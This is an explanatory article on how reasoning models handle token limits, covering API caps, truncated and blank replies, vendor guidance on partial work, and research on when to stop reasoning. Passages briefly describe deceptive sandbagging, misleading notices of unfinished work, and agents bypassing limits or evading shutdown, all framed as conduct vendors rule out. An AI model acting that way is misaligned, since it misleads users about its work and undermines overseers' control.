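# How reasoning models should behave when they are about to exhaust their token budget

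## What happens when a reasoning model reaches its token limit?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a reasoning trace, in which it tries approaches and checks them, before it writes the final answer for the user. Both the trace and the answer are made of tokens, which are units of text, often words or parts of words, and both count toward the same limit. If the trace runs long, few tokens may remain for the answer, and the user can end up with half a reply or none. This raises the question of whether a model nearing its limit should answer at once, narrow the task, hand over partial work, or admit that it could not finish.

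The same text can take up more tokens on one model than on another. According to Anthropic's migration guide, a text may take up to about 35 percent more tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 and later Opus models than on their predecessors. A limit that was high enough for an older model can therefore cut off the same answer on a newer one.

The trace can be much longer than the answer, and users often don't see it. OpenAI says it can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI doesn't show the text of the trace in its interface, but it charges for the trace as output and reports how many tokens it used. A Claude reply typically has a thinking block followed by a text block. In Opus models from 4.7 onward, the thinking block is empty unless the developer asks for a summary.

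The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents and tool results, and the new output, including its trace, all count toward it. Most current Claude models have a window of 1 million tokens and can generate up to 128,000 tokens in one request. Older ones have a window of 200,000 tokens.

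### The kinds of limit

A model can see a token limit only if someone puts it in the text the model reads. Models are often given a limit that nothing enforces, or held to one they can't see.

| Limit | Who sets it | Enforced? | Can the model see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output cap | The developer, on each request | Yes | Not on Claude |
| Thinking budget | The developer | On Claude, only as a target | Yes, on the Claude models that accept one |
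| Context window | The company that makes the model | Yes | On some models |
| Advisory budget | The developer | No | Yes |
| Limit on money or time | Whoever runs the agent | Yes, by the software around the model | Only if that software passes it on |

The developer, meaning the person whose program sends requests to the model, sets an output cap in each request. Anthropic's interface calls this number max_tokens and OpenAI's calls it max_output_tokens, and it covers the reasoning trace and the answer together. Anthropic's *Create a Message* defines it as an absolute maximum, so a model may stop well before reaching it. Anthropic says the interface does not pass the number to Claude, "so the model is not aware of it".

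A thinking budget applies only to the trace. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* requires developers to set it to at least 1,024 tokens and normally below the output cap, which leaves some room for the answer. The interface writes the budget into the prompt as a target, and the output cap remains the actual limit. Anthropic is phasing out this setting. Claude models from 4.7 onward reject it, and developers instead choose an effort level from low to max. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* describes effort as soft guidance on how willing Claude should be to think and how deeply. The effort level also goes into the prompt, but it doesn't show how many tokens remain.

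The context window can end a response before it reaches the output cap. If the prompt alone exceeds the window, Anthropic's API returns an error. If the prompt fits but the prompt plus the cap does not, recent models accept the request and generate until the window is full. With a 200,000-token window and a 195,000-token prompt, the model has 5,000 tokens left for its trace and answer, even if the cap is higher. Some Claude models, including Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, receive a running count of the space left in the window, but Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus models since 4.7 do not.

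For those newer models, Anthropic offers an advisory budget for agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, using tools and reading their results. In Anthropic's *Task budgets*, the developer sets a total of at least 20,000 tokens for the whole task, and Claude receives a countdown as it works. Claude does not have to stop when the countdown reaches zero, and may overrun to finish a step if breaking off halfway would do more harm. The output cap still applies to each request, and can cut a response short even when most of the task budget remains.

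The last kind of limit is enforced by the harness, the software that runs an agent's tools, tracks its spending and stops it when necessary. OpenAI's *Build a per-run spending controller with the Responses API* (2026) describes a harness with a spending limit. Before each request, the controller counts the input tokens and reserves the most that the response could cost. When the response arrives, it records the actual cost and returns the difference to the budget. If the next request could exceed the balance, the controller does not send it. The agent therefore stops between steps rather than mid-sentence, but the task may be unfinished. Docker's *Budget* documents a similar feature in the company's agent tool, which lets a user cap money, tokens and working time together, for example at 50 cents, 100,000 tokens and ten minutes. When a run exceeds one of these limits, it stops with a message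 naming the limit.

That message is for the person watching. Whether the model gets any notice depends on how the harness is written. The open-source project behind Bernstein's *Task budgets countdown* by default gives the agent one final turn once a fifth or less of its budget remains.

### One request, three endings

Suppose a tenants' advice service runs a program that sends a lease to a model and asks which clauses a tenant should challenge. The developer has set an output cap of 4,000 tokens, and a full answer takes about 900. (The token counts are invented for illustration.)

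With a 4,000-token limit, a model might use 2,500 tokens for its reasoning trace and 900 for its answer, then stop on its own with 600 left. Claude's API returns the full text with the stop reason "end_turn", and OpenAI's returns it with the status "completed".

With a more complicated lease, the reasoning trace takes 3,500 tokens, leaving 500 for the same answer. The text breaks off halfway through a sentence about the deposit. Anthropic's API returns the stop reason "max_tokens", while OpenAI's returns the status "incomplete" with the reason "max_output_tokens". The program still receives the partial text from either API.

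A program can easily miss that a reply was cut off. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* classes a truncated reply as a successful response, not an error, so a program that checks only for errors will show the tenant the fragment as if it were the full advice. A break in mid-sentence gives the tenant a clue, but if the cap had fallen at the end of a paragraph, the tenant could not have told from the text that the advice on two further clauses was missing. If the program displays the answer as the model writes it, the stop reason arrives only near the end, after the tenant has read most of the text.

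Anthropic tells developers to check the stop reason of every response and to append a notice to any truncated reply. Its sample code can also ask Claude to continue from where it left off, making up to three requests in all. If Claude reaches the token limit while writing a tool call, the call is unusable, and the developer has to repeat the request with a higher limit.

In the third ending, the trace reaches 4,000 tokens and the interface stops generation before the model writes any answer. The flags are the same as in the second ending: "max_tokens" from Anthropic and "incomplete" from OpenAI. The program therefore has to check the reply for text to tell a partial answer from a missing one. OpenAI's sample code does this, printing any partial output or, if there is none, a message that the tokens ran out during reasoning. Anthropic's sample function for truncated replies would show the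 tenant only a truncation notice. The service pays for all 4,000 tokens either way.

### The blank reply

Developers run into this third ending. *Responses API* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, gives a short program that reproduces it in OpenAI's current interface. The program asks gpt-5.2-codex to run a repository's unit tests and report which ones failed, with output capped at 400 tokens. The reply could contain reasoning items but no message, even though the usage record showed that tokens had been used.

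The poster then tested a different prompt, about a web security flaw, at three effort levels and two caps, with five trials at each setting. At low effort, two of five replies were blank with a cap of 350 tokens and none with a cap of 400. At medium effort, two of five were blank with either cap. At high effort, all ten were blank. The short prompt about unit tests also produced five blanks out of five at high effort, even with the cap raised to 800. These samples come from one user and one model and are too small to estimate a rate reliably. Still, one would expect more blanks at higher effort, since the trace gets longer while the cap stays the same.

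The poster's program gave the model no tools, so the model could not run any tests in response to the unit-test prompt. A useful reply would have been one sentence saying so, which fits easily within the 400-token allowance. At high effort, the model spent twice that allowance on its trace without writing the sentence.

Another forum user answered that the behaviour was "completely expected" because the interface cuts the model off at the developer's limit, even if it is still reasoning. This describes the mechanism correctly, and OpenAI's guide warns that a response can run out of tokens before producing any visible output. The guide recommends reserving at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning trace and answer when a developer first tries these models, more than sixty times the cap in the forum example. The original poster accepted the explanation but wanted the documentation to state that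 the message may be absent altogether, and to recommend detecting this and retrying a limited number of times with a higher cap or lower effort.

A high token limit makes an empty reply less likely but doesn't rule it out. In *Thinking ate all the tokens and hit MAX_TOKENS*, on Google's developer forum, NeonByteNomad posted a record from Gemini 2.5 Pro in which the reasoning trace used 65,535 tokens and the content was empty. The advice in reply was to set a much lower thinking budget, such as 1,024 tokens, or to switch to Gemini 3 Pro with a low thinking level.

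Users can also get a blank reply when the reasoning trace hasn't used the whole budget, and they can't tell the two cases apart. In *Gpt-5.4 ignores reasoning_effort="none" when max_completion_tokens is used*, users of Chat Completions, OpenAI's older interface, report that when a reply hits the cap, the interface withholds even the text the model has already written. One user says that an answer of about 500 tokens never appeared under caps of 300, 400 or 500, but appeared in full once the cap was high enough. Someone on the thread suggested the newer interface as a workaround and said that engineers were looking into the problem.

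### Limits the model cannot see

If the tenants' service uses Claude, nothing in the text the model reads mentions the 4,000-token cap in any of the three endings, so it has no more reason to shorten its trace on the complicated lease than on the simple one. It also can't react when it reaches the cap, because the interface stops generation after an ordinary token. Any warning to the tenant therefore has to come from the program. An advisory budget would not help with a request this small, because the minimum for one is five times the cap.

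The developer can still tell the model about the limit in the prompt. OpenAI's help page on response length suggests an instruction that allows the model 100 tokens and tells it to say "Need more room" if that is too few. This instruction doesn't enforce the limit, and the model may misjudge the length of its answer. But unlike a hidden cap, it gives the model a chance to choose a shorter answer or report that the space is too small.

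A model that cannot see its token limit cannot plan for it or warn the user about it, though habits such as brevity may happen to help. If the limit leaves the user with a poor response, responsibility for fixing the problem lies with the developer who set the limit or whoever wrote the program that ignored the flag indicating that the output was cut off. Asking a model to pace itself, or to say that it is about to run out, makes sense only when something in its context shows that few tokens remain.

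## What do developers ask of a model that is running out of room?

OpenAI wrote guidance on this before it released its first reasoning model. The first draft of its *Model Spec* (2024), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a section on the length of replies. OpenAI meant the draft for its researchers and the people who prepare its training data, and had not yet used it in that form.

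In the draft, OpenAI wrote that if a developer sets an output cap other than the default, it will tell the model the cap so that the model can adjust its reply and avoid truncation. OpenAI had in mind caps as low as 64 tokens, enough for two or three sentences. Anthropic, by contrast, does not tell Claude the cap.

The same section gives reasons for long replies and for short ones. A model should be thorough, do laborious tasks without complaint, and produce something the user can use immediately rather than a partial version that needs more work. It should also avoid replies that a token limit will interrupt, and padding, which wastes the reader's time and the developer's money. These aims often don't conflict. If a user asks for a list of every week between late November 2023 and early May 2024, OpenAI wants all 23 lines and rejects a reply that offers to count the weeks and suggests a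 date calculator.

### A file that does not fit

A developer's token cap and a user's request conflict when the request needs a reply longer than the cap. In OpenAI's worked example, the developer has capped the reply at 1,024 tokens. The user pastes in a Python file longer than that and asks the model to rename all the variables from camelCase (userName) to snake_case (user_name). The new file will be about as long as the old one, so it can't fit in one reply.

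The approved reply first explains that the whole file won't fit within the length limit, so the model will send it in parts. It then gives part one, which stops at the end of a complete function, and invites the user to type "continue" or "c" for the next part.

OpenAI rejects three other replies:

- **The cut-off file.** The model starts on the file without any warning and hits the cap at "def get_", partway through the name of a function. The user may have nearly as much code as in the approved reply, but the last line is broken and nothing explains why.
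- **The refusal.** The model replies that the output is too long and stops there. That is true of a single message but not of the conversation, since a few messages would do the job. The user gets nothing, although the model had 1,024 tokens to spend.
- **The abridged file.** The model announces that it will show the general pattern and shorten some portions, which the user can fill in.

The abridged file fits in the remaining budget and its omissions are clearly marked, but the user still has to rename the variables in the missing sections, which is the tedious work they wanted the model to do. If they fill the gaps by pasting in the old code, that code will still use the old names and the program will probably fail.

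A model can sometimes narrow a task, and OpenAI (2025) approves of this in its later guidance on spoken conversation. When a user planning a 30th birthday party asks what to consider, the approved reply mentions a few things and offers to provide a detailed list, while the rejected one goes through everything. A short overview of party planning is useful by itself, unlike a file with parts missing.

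The lease from the tenants' advice service falls somewhere between the two. The model has 500 tokens left for a 900-token answer. Clauses in a lease don't come in order of importance, so the tenant would probably be better off with full advice on the two clauses most worth challenging, plus a line naming the others, than with the first half of the advice and an offer of the rest, as in the file example.

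### What OpenAI has changed since

The October 2025 edition of the Spec keeps the file example and adds a short label to each reply, with the approved one labeled "Inform user of limits, do first part, offer to continue". OpenAI classes the whole section as a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of instruction. Users and developers can override guidelines implicitly, so the abridged version is acceptable if a user asks for "just the gist".

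The rule against lying is one level higher, and only an explicit instruction can override it. It covers both false statements and lies of omission, which OpenAI defines as deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. The model should also be forthright about what it has done. The two levels imply that the model may do less on a hint from the user, but may not hide this without an explicit instruction. Another rule, which nobody can override, covers instructions the model cannot fulfil. The model should state the problem explicitly and follow the remaining instructions, or refuse if it cannot proceed.

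The file example suits a reasoning model less well. For the models of early 2024, the 1,024 tokens had to hold only the reply. A reasoning model's trace counts toward the same cap, so if the model uses 700 tokens to work out where to split the file, it has 324 left for part one. It needs an answer reserve, meaning tokens it keeps back so that it can write the final answer in full, but the example doesn't show how large that reserve should be. The model also may not be told the cap at all. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI still listed the setting that specifies the cap among features it was "building support for".

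OpenAI revised the Spec again in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update removed "outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI doesn't specify there whether it removed the file example, or whether the new section's "limits" include token limits.

On its alignment blog, OpenAI reports overall compliance with its Model Spec of 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so a model could score well and still handle length limits badly.

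### When the reasoning is unfinished

Renaming variables is easy to split up because the model can do every part, but half of the reasoning on a hard maths problem rarely yields half of the answer. When the model runs short of tokens on such a problem, it can either guess or admit that it hasn't solved it.

OpenAI's guidance on uncertainty, which is nearly the same in both editions, bears on this choice. It ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst:

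1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

The accompanying example is a competition problem about fitting boxes inside a sphere. The best reply is a correct solution. OpenAI marks two other replies as having minor issues. In one, the model tries two approaches, admits that it couldn't solve the problem and offers to keep trying. In the other, it answers 337 but points out an assumption it isn't sure of, and again offers to continue. A confident wrong solution is a violation, and so is replying that the question is too hard. The example doesn't mention a token limit, but a model that has used most of its budget on reasoning is in much the same position.

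The ranking doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, so it isn't enough to determine when a guess is worth making. Suppose a hedged right answer is better than no answer by *a*, and a hedged wrong answer is worse than no answer by *b*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, guessing is better on average when *p* × *a* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *b*, or when *p* is greater than *b* / (*a* + *b*). If *a* and *b* are equal, the model should guess whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If *b* is three times *a*, it should guess only when its chance of being right is above 75 percent.

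OpenAI gives no such numbers, but it asks for more caution where an error could cause financial loss or physical harm. A tenant who withholds rent because of a bad guess could lose their home, so *b* is large in that case. The calculation also depends on the model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A model that is overconfident about half-finished reasoning will guess too often.

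### Helping only in part

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. It says that once Claude has decided to help with all or part of a task, it should either help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short. Claude should not engage in deceptive sandbagging, which means intentionally giving a weaker answer while implying that it is the best it can do.

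The passage is about how much Claude chooses to help, and a token limit isn't a choice. A model that stops after six clauses of a twelve-clause lease because it is almost out of tokens is not sandbagging. But if it then presents its advice as a review of the whole lease, it misleads the tenant as badly as sandbagging would, so the request to make shortfalls clear fits this case too.

A less obvious case is a model that starts saving tokens too early. It might know its budget, check three clauses with most of its tokens unused, and tell the tenant that space was limited. It has disclosed that the review is partial, but its reason is misleading because it had room to do more. This is much closer to what Anthropic rules out. A notice of incomplete work should therefore be accurate about both what is missing and why.

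Claude doesn't have to share its reasons for declining part of a task. But when the reason is a token limit, it should usually say so, because the person can then raise the limit or ask for the remaining clauses in a second message.

### Permission to go on

In September 2025 OpenAI added principles for agents that treat a limit more strictly than the length section does. An agent should work within an agreed scope of autonomy, which covers what it may do, what side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause. OpenAI suggests recording the scope in a form with fields for a maximum cost and a latest finishing time. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline.

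OpenAI requires every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the agent stops acting until someone confirms a new scope. If the agent can't finish within the scope, it should notify the user and seek approval, even if continuing looks better for the user. OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue computing resources or evade shutdown as goals in themselves. An agent that is short of tokens may therefore ask for more, but it shouldn't bypass the limit. Anthropic's advisory budgets, which Claude may overrun, are more lenient.

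The model in the file example can put the notice and the work in the same reply, but an agent that leaves all its explanations until the end may be stopped before it can give them. OpenAI wants an agent to prepare for an abrupt shutdown before it takes a step it can't undo, for instance by backing up its work, doing a trial run, or documenting what it has done and how to reverse it.

### When a program reads the reply

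This advice about notices depends on someone reading them, but the reply often goes straight into another program built to take only code or data in a fixed format.

The 2024 draft handled this with a setting called "interactive", which let the model ask questions and chat. When it was off, OpenAI wanted exactly the content and format requested, even if the request was somewhat ambiguous. The October 2025 edition no longer lists the setting among the fields of a message. In its examples, the model has to go by the developer's wording, such as an instruction to output only the modified code.

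In one pair of examples, the model has to add type annotations to a function that should find the smallest number in a list but returns zero whenever all the numbers are positive. In a chat, OpenAI wants the model to add the annotations and mention the bug. If the developer has asked for code alone, OpenAI wants it to add the annotations and leave the bug in place without comment.

In the file example, the developer instructs the model to reply to the user in Markdown, so a person will read the reply. If the developer had asked for code alone, the approved reply would have failed, because its opening sentence isn't valid Python and a program won't send "continue" unless its developer has planned for that.

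Omitting the notice and sending a tidy first part would be worse. Because the model ended the reply itself, the interface would report it as complete, and the program might overwrite the user's file with only its first half. The reply that breaks off at "def get_" is safer because a program that checks the status can discard it and retry with a higher cap.

Sometimes the model can put the notice inside the format. For example, it can end a Python file with a comment saying that the remaining functions are missing. This follows OpenAI's rule that a model should be explicit about what it can't do while keeping to the correct style. Python will ignore the comment, but a person who opens the file may see it. JSON, a common data format, doesn't allow comments, so the developer has to provide a place for the notice.

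In one example from the 2024 draft, the developer bans ordinary messages and gives the model two functions, one for responses and one for clarifying questions. OpenAI approves when the model uses the second to ask its question. A developer could similarly add a field for unfinished work, with a yes-or-no value for whether the job is complete and a list of what remains. Without such a field, the model may have to either break the format or hide that the work is unfinished. Breaking the format usually does less harm, because a program that can't read a reply tends to fail at once, while an incomplete file can go unnoticed for weeks.

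## When should a model stop reasoning and write its answer?

A model needs to stop reasoning while it has enough tokens left to write its answer and to say if its work is unfinished. But if it stops early, it may give a wrong answer that another thousand tokens of reasoning would have corrected. Computer scientists studied this trade-off in the 1980s, when they were designing programs for robots and hospitals, and those programs had to act before a calculation was complete. Much of their theory also applies to reasoning models.

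### Interrupting a calculation

*An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) describes a robot beside a conveyor belt. Someone behind a partition puts objects on the belt at irregular intervals. Once an object comes into view, the robot must classify it and send it to the right bin before it reaches the end of the belt. The longer the robot analyses its camera image, the more likely it is to classify the object correctly, but a correct classification is useless once the object has gone past.

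Dean and Boddy proposed anytime algorithms for problems like this. A user can stop such an algorithm at any moment and get some answer, and the answers improve in a well-behaved way the longer it runs. It can also pause and resume with almost no overhead. They plotted the value of the answer against the time spent and called the curve a performance profile. If the profile shows diminishing returns, each extra second adds no more than the one before. If it shows "one-shot improvement", the output is worth nothing until the calculation finishes and gains nothing afterward.

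A reasoning trace that hits the output cap before the answer begins is worth nothing to the user. With budget forcing, software can end the trace at any point and make the model answer, so reasoning becomes more like an anytime algorithm, which can be interrupted and still return a result.

It also matters whether the program is given its deadline. A contract algorithm receives its running time in advance and may have no answer if someone stops it sooner. An interruptible algorithm must always have an answer ready. Claude's output cap, which the model can't see, interrupts it without warning, while a budget written into the prompt puts the model in a position closer to that of a contract algorithm.

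Russell and Zilberstein (1991), in *Composing Real-Time Systems*, suggested a way to make a contract algorithm, which must be given its running time in advance, interruptible. The algorithm is run repeatedly, with the length doubled each time, and the answer from the last complete run is kept. Suppose a model makes attempts of 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and is interrupted after 7,400. The fourth attempt is 100 tokens short of finishing, so the user gets the answer from the 2,000-token attempt. In the worst case, the last complete run is about a quarter of the total length, and no other sequence of lengths on a single processor guarantees a larger fraction. A model that knew it had 7,400 tokens could have used them all on one attempt, so hiding the limit can leave the user with an answer from a much shorter attempt.

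Sometimes several problems compete for the same budget. When a few objects are on the belt and returns are diminishing, Dean and Boddy's robot gives its next slice of time to whichever object would benefit most. Reasoning models are not good at dividing a budget this way. In *R³-Bench* (2026), six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, worked on six problems under one shared budget. On average, they got 1.16 fewer problems right than the best split of the same tokens would have allowed. No model could be expected to match that split, which relies on hindsight, but in one of the two budget settings, giving every problem an equal share would have beaten four of the six models. The models were more likely to run out of budget on problems that came later in the sequence.

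*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) also found that models divide a shared reasoning budget badly, this time in an exam where each question showed its point value. This happened even though the models didn't need to save tokens for their final answers, which they gave in a separate turn that didn't count toward the budget.

### The value of more reasoning

For a single problem, the model has to decide whether more reasoning is worth the resources it would use. Horvitz, in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (written in 1987, posted online in 2013), separated the value of a calculation's result from the drawbacks of calculating, such as delay. If delay does enough harm, a rough method can be better than a complete analysis, even when its result is known not to be the best possible.

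*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) defines the expected value of computation, in its simplest form, as the expected improvement in the result minus what is lost by computing longer. Its example is a 75-year-old woman in intensive care with sudden trouble breathing. If she is in respiratory failure and doesn't get a ventilator at once, her heart may stop. If her trouble is milder, the ventilator could lead to a long hospital stay and a high risk of fatal pneumonia. A program estimates the probability of respiratory failure and should recommend the ventilator only if that probability is above a threshold.

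More calculation helps only if it could move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30 percent, the current estimate is 90 percent, and further calculation could not bring it below 60 percent. The program should make its recommendation now, because it would make the same one whatever it found. This suggests that a reasoning model wastes tokens when it checks an answer and the check has no chance of changing it.

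Russell and Wefald developed a similar measure in 1991, the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in a decision from performing one computation and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for all the computation used. When no computation has a positive value, the program should stop and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to language models. Including the later computations matters because setting up an equation, for example, may not improve the answer until the model has also solved it. A model that judged each step separately might stop before solving it.

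A hard token limit adds another cost, which is that the answer may no longer fit. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a truncated or wrong one is worth 0. Let *p* be the chance that the model is right if it stops now, and *q* the chance if it reasons for another stretch. Let *F* be the chance that the answer fits in the remaining tokens now, and *G* the chance after that stretch. If the tokens themselves cost *k*, the model should continue when

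(*q* − *p*) × *G* > *p* × (*F* − *G*) + *k*

The left side of the rule is the gain in accuracy, which counts only if the answer still fits in the remaining budget. The right side is the risk of losing an answer that was already right, plus the price of the tokens. The model should apply the rule to longer stretches of reasoning as well as the next short one, and continue if any of them passes.

A fixed threshold can be enough in other settings. According to *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026), Hammar and colleagues derived a stopping threshold for models that repeatedly refine their own output, and it doesn't depend on how many rounds remain. But a model that still has to fit its answer under a cap must account for the remaining tokens, because *G* falls as the cap gets closer.

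### A worked example

Suppose a model has 8,000 tokens for its reasoning trace and answer together. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its chance of being right is 0.80 after 6,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.82 after 6,500 and 0.84 after 7,000. The answer takes 600 tokens with probability 0.8 and 1,500 with probability 0.2, and the model can't predict which. The example ignores the price of tokens for now.

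| Tokens of reasoning | Tokens left for the answer | Chance of being right | Chance that the answer fits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 2,000 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 6,500 | 1,500 | 0.82 | 1.0 | 0.82 |
| 7,000 | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 0.672 |

The model should stop reasoning at 6,500 tokens. Continuing to 7,000 gains 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 from better accuracy but loses 0.82 × 0.2 = 0.164 because long answers no longer fit. Even if the extra 500 tokens made the model always right, it would score only 0.80, compared with 0.82 if it stopped at 6,500.

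The answer reserve in this case is 1,500 tokens, the length of a long answer. If the model reserved only 780 tokens, the average length, one in five answers would be cut off.

A truncated answer might keep some of its value, for instance if the model puts its conclusion first. But truncated answers would have to be worth about 88 percent as much as complete ones for 7,000 tokens to be the better stopping point. Knowing the answer's length in advance would help more. A model that stopped at 7,000 for short answers and at 6,500 for long ones would score 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.82 = 0.836. A model that could keep every answer to 600 tokens without making any of them less useful could always reason to 7,000 and score 0.84.

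The price of tokens could move the stopping point earlier. Going from 6,000 to 6,500 tokens raises the chance of a right answer by 0.02. If a right answer is worth one dollar, those 500 tokens are worth buying only if they cost less than two cents in total.

The reserve for the answer may have to cover more than the write-up, because a model can keep solving the problem in its answer. In *EntroCut*, Yan, Liu and Wang (2026) ended a small model's reasoning early on competition maths problems. The model got 38.1 percent right when it could keep working in its answer, but 17.2 percent when it had to give a result immediately. The continued work took about 2,700 tokens per problem, far more than it takes to write down a number.

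### When a wrong answer is worse than none

In the example, a wrong answer scored the same as no answer. If a right answer is worth 1, an admitted non-answer 0 and a wrong answer −*c*, the earlier threshold for guessing becomes

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If *c* is 2, the model needs a better than two-thirds chance of being right.

A chance of 0.82 is high enough, so the model should still answer at 6,500 tokens, where it scores 0.82 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46. It would score 0.40 at 6,000. At 7,000 it would score 0.8 × (0.84 − 0.16 × 2) = 0.416, if whoever receives a truncated answer treats it as no answer. The gap between 6,500 and 7,000 is smaller than before because truncation now discards some wrong answers that would have done harm. If *c* were above about 2.85, stopping at 7,000 would score higher than stopping at 6,500.

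Truncation is a crude way to avoid errors, though, because it removes long answers whether or not they are right. A model that can tell which problems it is unsure of can do better by skipping them. Suppose the average of 0.82 comes from a 0.92 chance of being right on three-quarters of the problems and a 0.52 chance on the rest. If *c* is 2, answering everything scores 0.46, while answering only the problems above the two-thirds threshold scores 0.75 × (0.92 − 0.08 × 2) = 0.57.

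A model that has a good answer should stop and write it, but one below the threshold may do better to keep reasoning. If it has a 50 percent chance of being right after 4,000 tokens and has enough tokens left to continue, further reasoning may raise that chance above two-thirds. Such a model also needs a smaller reserve. If it still has no good answer at 6,500 tokens, it could use most of the last 1,500 on another attempt, as long as it keeps enough for a sentence saying that it hasn't solved the problem.

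### Estimating when the answer is ready

These rules depend on the chance that the model is right, which nobody can read directly from a trace. One way to estimate it is to ask the model for an answer early. In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) copy the trace so far, add the marker that ends the reasoning and the words "Final answer:", and record what the model writes. They call this a probe. It doesn't change the original trace, so the model can continue from where it was.

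In one of their examples, Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model has to give Allen's age in ten years, which is 109. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Probes after 0 and 128 tokens gave 99, which is Allen's age now. Probes after 256 and 384 tokens gave 112 and 119. Probes after 512, 768 and 1,024 tokens all gave 109, so the second half of the model's reasoning only confirmed the answer it already had.

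In hindsight, the model could have stopped at 512 tokens, but it is harder to write a rule that would have stopped it there. Stopping after two matching probes in a row would have ended the reasoning at 128 tokens with the wrong answer, 99, while requiring three would have ended it at 1,024 and saved almost no tokens.

**Certainty.** A rule can also use the probability the model gives to each token of its probe answer. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Nogueira, Sun and colleagues, 2025) probes the model every 1,000 tokens and stops its reasoning when the probability of the least certain token in the answer reaches a threshold, such as 0.99. It uses the least certain token because one wrong digit makes a number wrong. If that probability is still too low when the budget ends, the model can abstain.

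They tested this on 30 competition problems with the same scoring: 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 1, abstaining raised the score of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus from 14.34 to 17.33. It barely helped a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, whose score rose from −1.38 to −0.78. These scores imply that the DeepSeek model gave about 14 right answers and 15 wrong ones with a certainty of at least 0.99. With *c* at 2, it should have abstained on all of them unless it had another way to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The Phi model was right about 84 percent of the time at that level of certainty, so it should have answered.

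Certainty also kept rising as the traces got longer, even after accuracy had levelled off. With a penalty of 1, the DeepSeek model would have scored best, at 6.91, by stopping at 11,000 tokens and abstaining on every problem where it had not yet reached the threshold. High certainty late in a long trace therefore seems to be weaker evidence than the same certainty early in the trace. Anyone using such a threshold needs to check it against known answers for their model.

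**Entropy.** Yan and colleagues measure entropy, or how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability. After a word such as "Wait", which often marks the end of one line of thought, their method probes the model and ends the reasoning if the average entropy is low. On problems from a 2024 competition, it cut a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average token count from 15,591 to 8,295, while accuracy fell from 29.2 to 28.8 percent. A 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell more, from 55.8 to 51.7 percent.

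They tested only these two small models and offer no guarantee about errors. The entropy signal itself may add little. On the 2025 problems, the larger model got 38.1 percent right with the signal and 37.0 percent when every trace was cut at a fixed length, using nearly the same number of tokens.

**A tested limit on errors.** Dong and colleagues test each stopping rule on questions with known answers before using it. They count a question as lost if the model gets it right with full reasoning but wrong when stopped early. They accept a rule only if they can be 95 percent confident that it loses at most 5 percent of questions. With 99 test questions, an accepted rule can lose at most one.

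This guarantee covers the average over many questions of the same kind, so users can infer little from it about any one answer. Questions the model would have got wrong anyway don't count as losses, so the user may still receive many wrong answers. The guarantee also doesn't carry over to other kinds of question. When Dong and colleagues applied rules tested on one benchmark to another, the losses exceeded 5 percent in 18 of 44 cases. Retesting the rules on the new questions brought the losses back under the limit.

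They also compared these rules with the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same length. Their procedure could choose from four single-signal rules, including ones based on certainty and agreement between answers, but it saved fewer tokens than a fixed cutoff in 13 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in wrong answers, only a very strict threshold keeps losses under 5 percent, and a strict threshold rarely stops a trace early.

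With Qwen3-32B, a rule trained on several signals saved 50.6 percent of tokens on school maths problems, compared with 33.6 percent for the fixed cutoff. On multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the trained rule saved less than the fixed cutoff, 19.2 percent compared with 33.4 percent. A developer with a set of test questions should therefore try the fixed cutoff first.

The stopping rules that Dong and colleagues tested always return an answer. They describe another method, Conformal Thinking, which has one threshold for stopping with a confident answer and another for giving up on a question the model is unlikely to solve. This method suits tasks where a wrong answer is worse than none.

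All these methods need the trace, and most also need the model's token probabilities. Someone running an open model has both. A developer who receives only the answer and perhaps a summary of the trace can't run the probes and has to rely on the company's settings or on the model's own judgement.

**A shared token budget.** Some methods guarantee that the model stays within its budget, but not that it produces an answer. *BOSS* (Chang, Li et al., 2026) has a model write several solutions to one problem and counts the tokens in every prompt and reply toward a single total. Before each request, the program checks that the prompt and the longest reply it allows would fit in the remaining budget. OpenAI's spending controller does the same with money.

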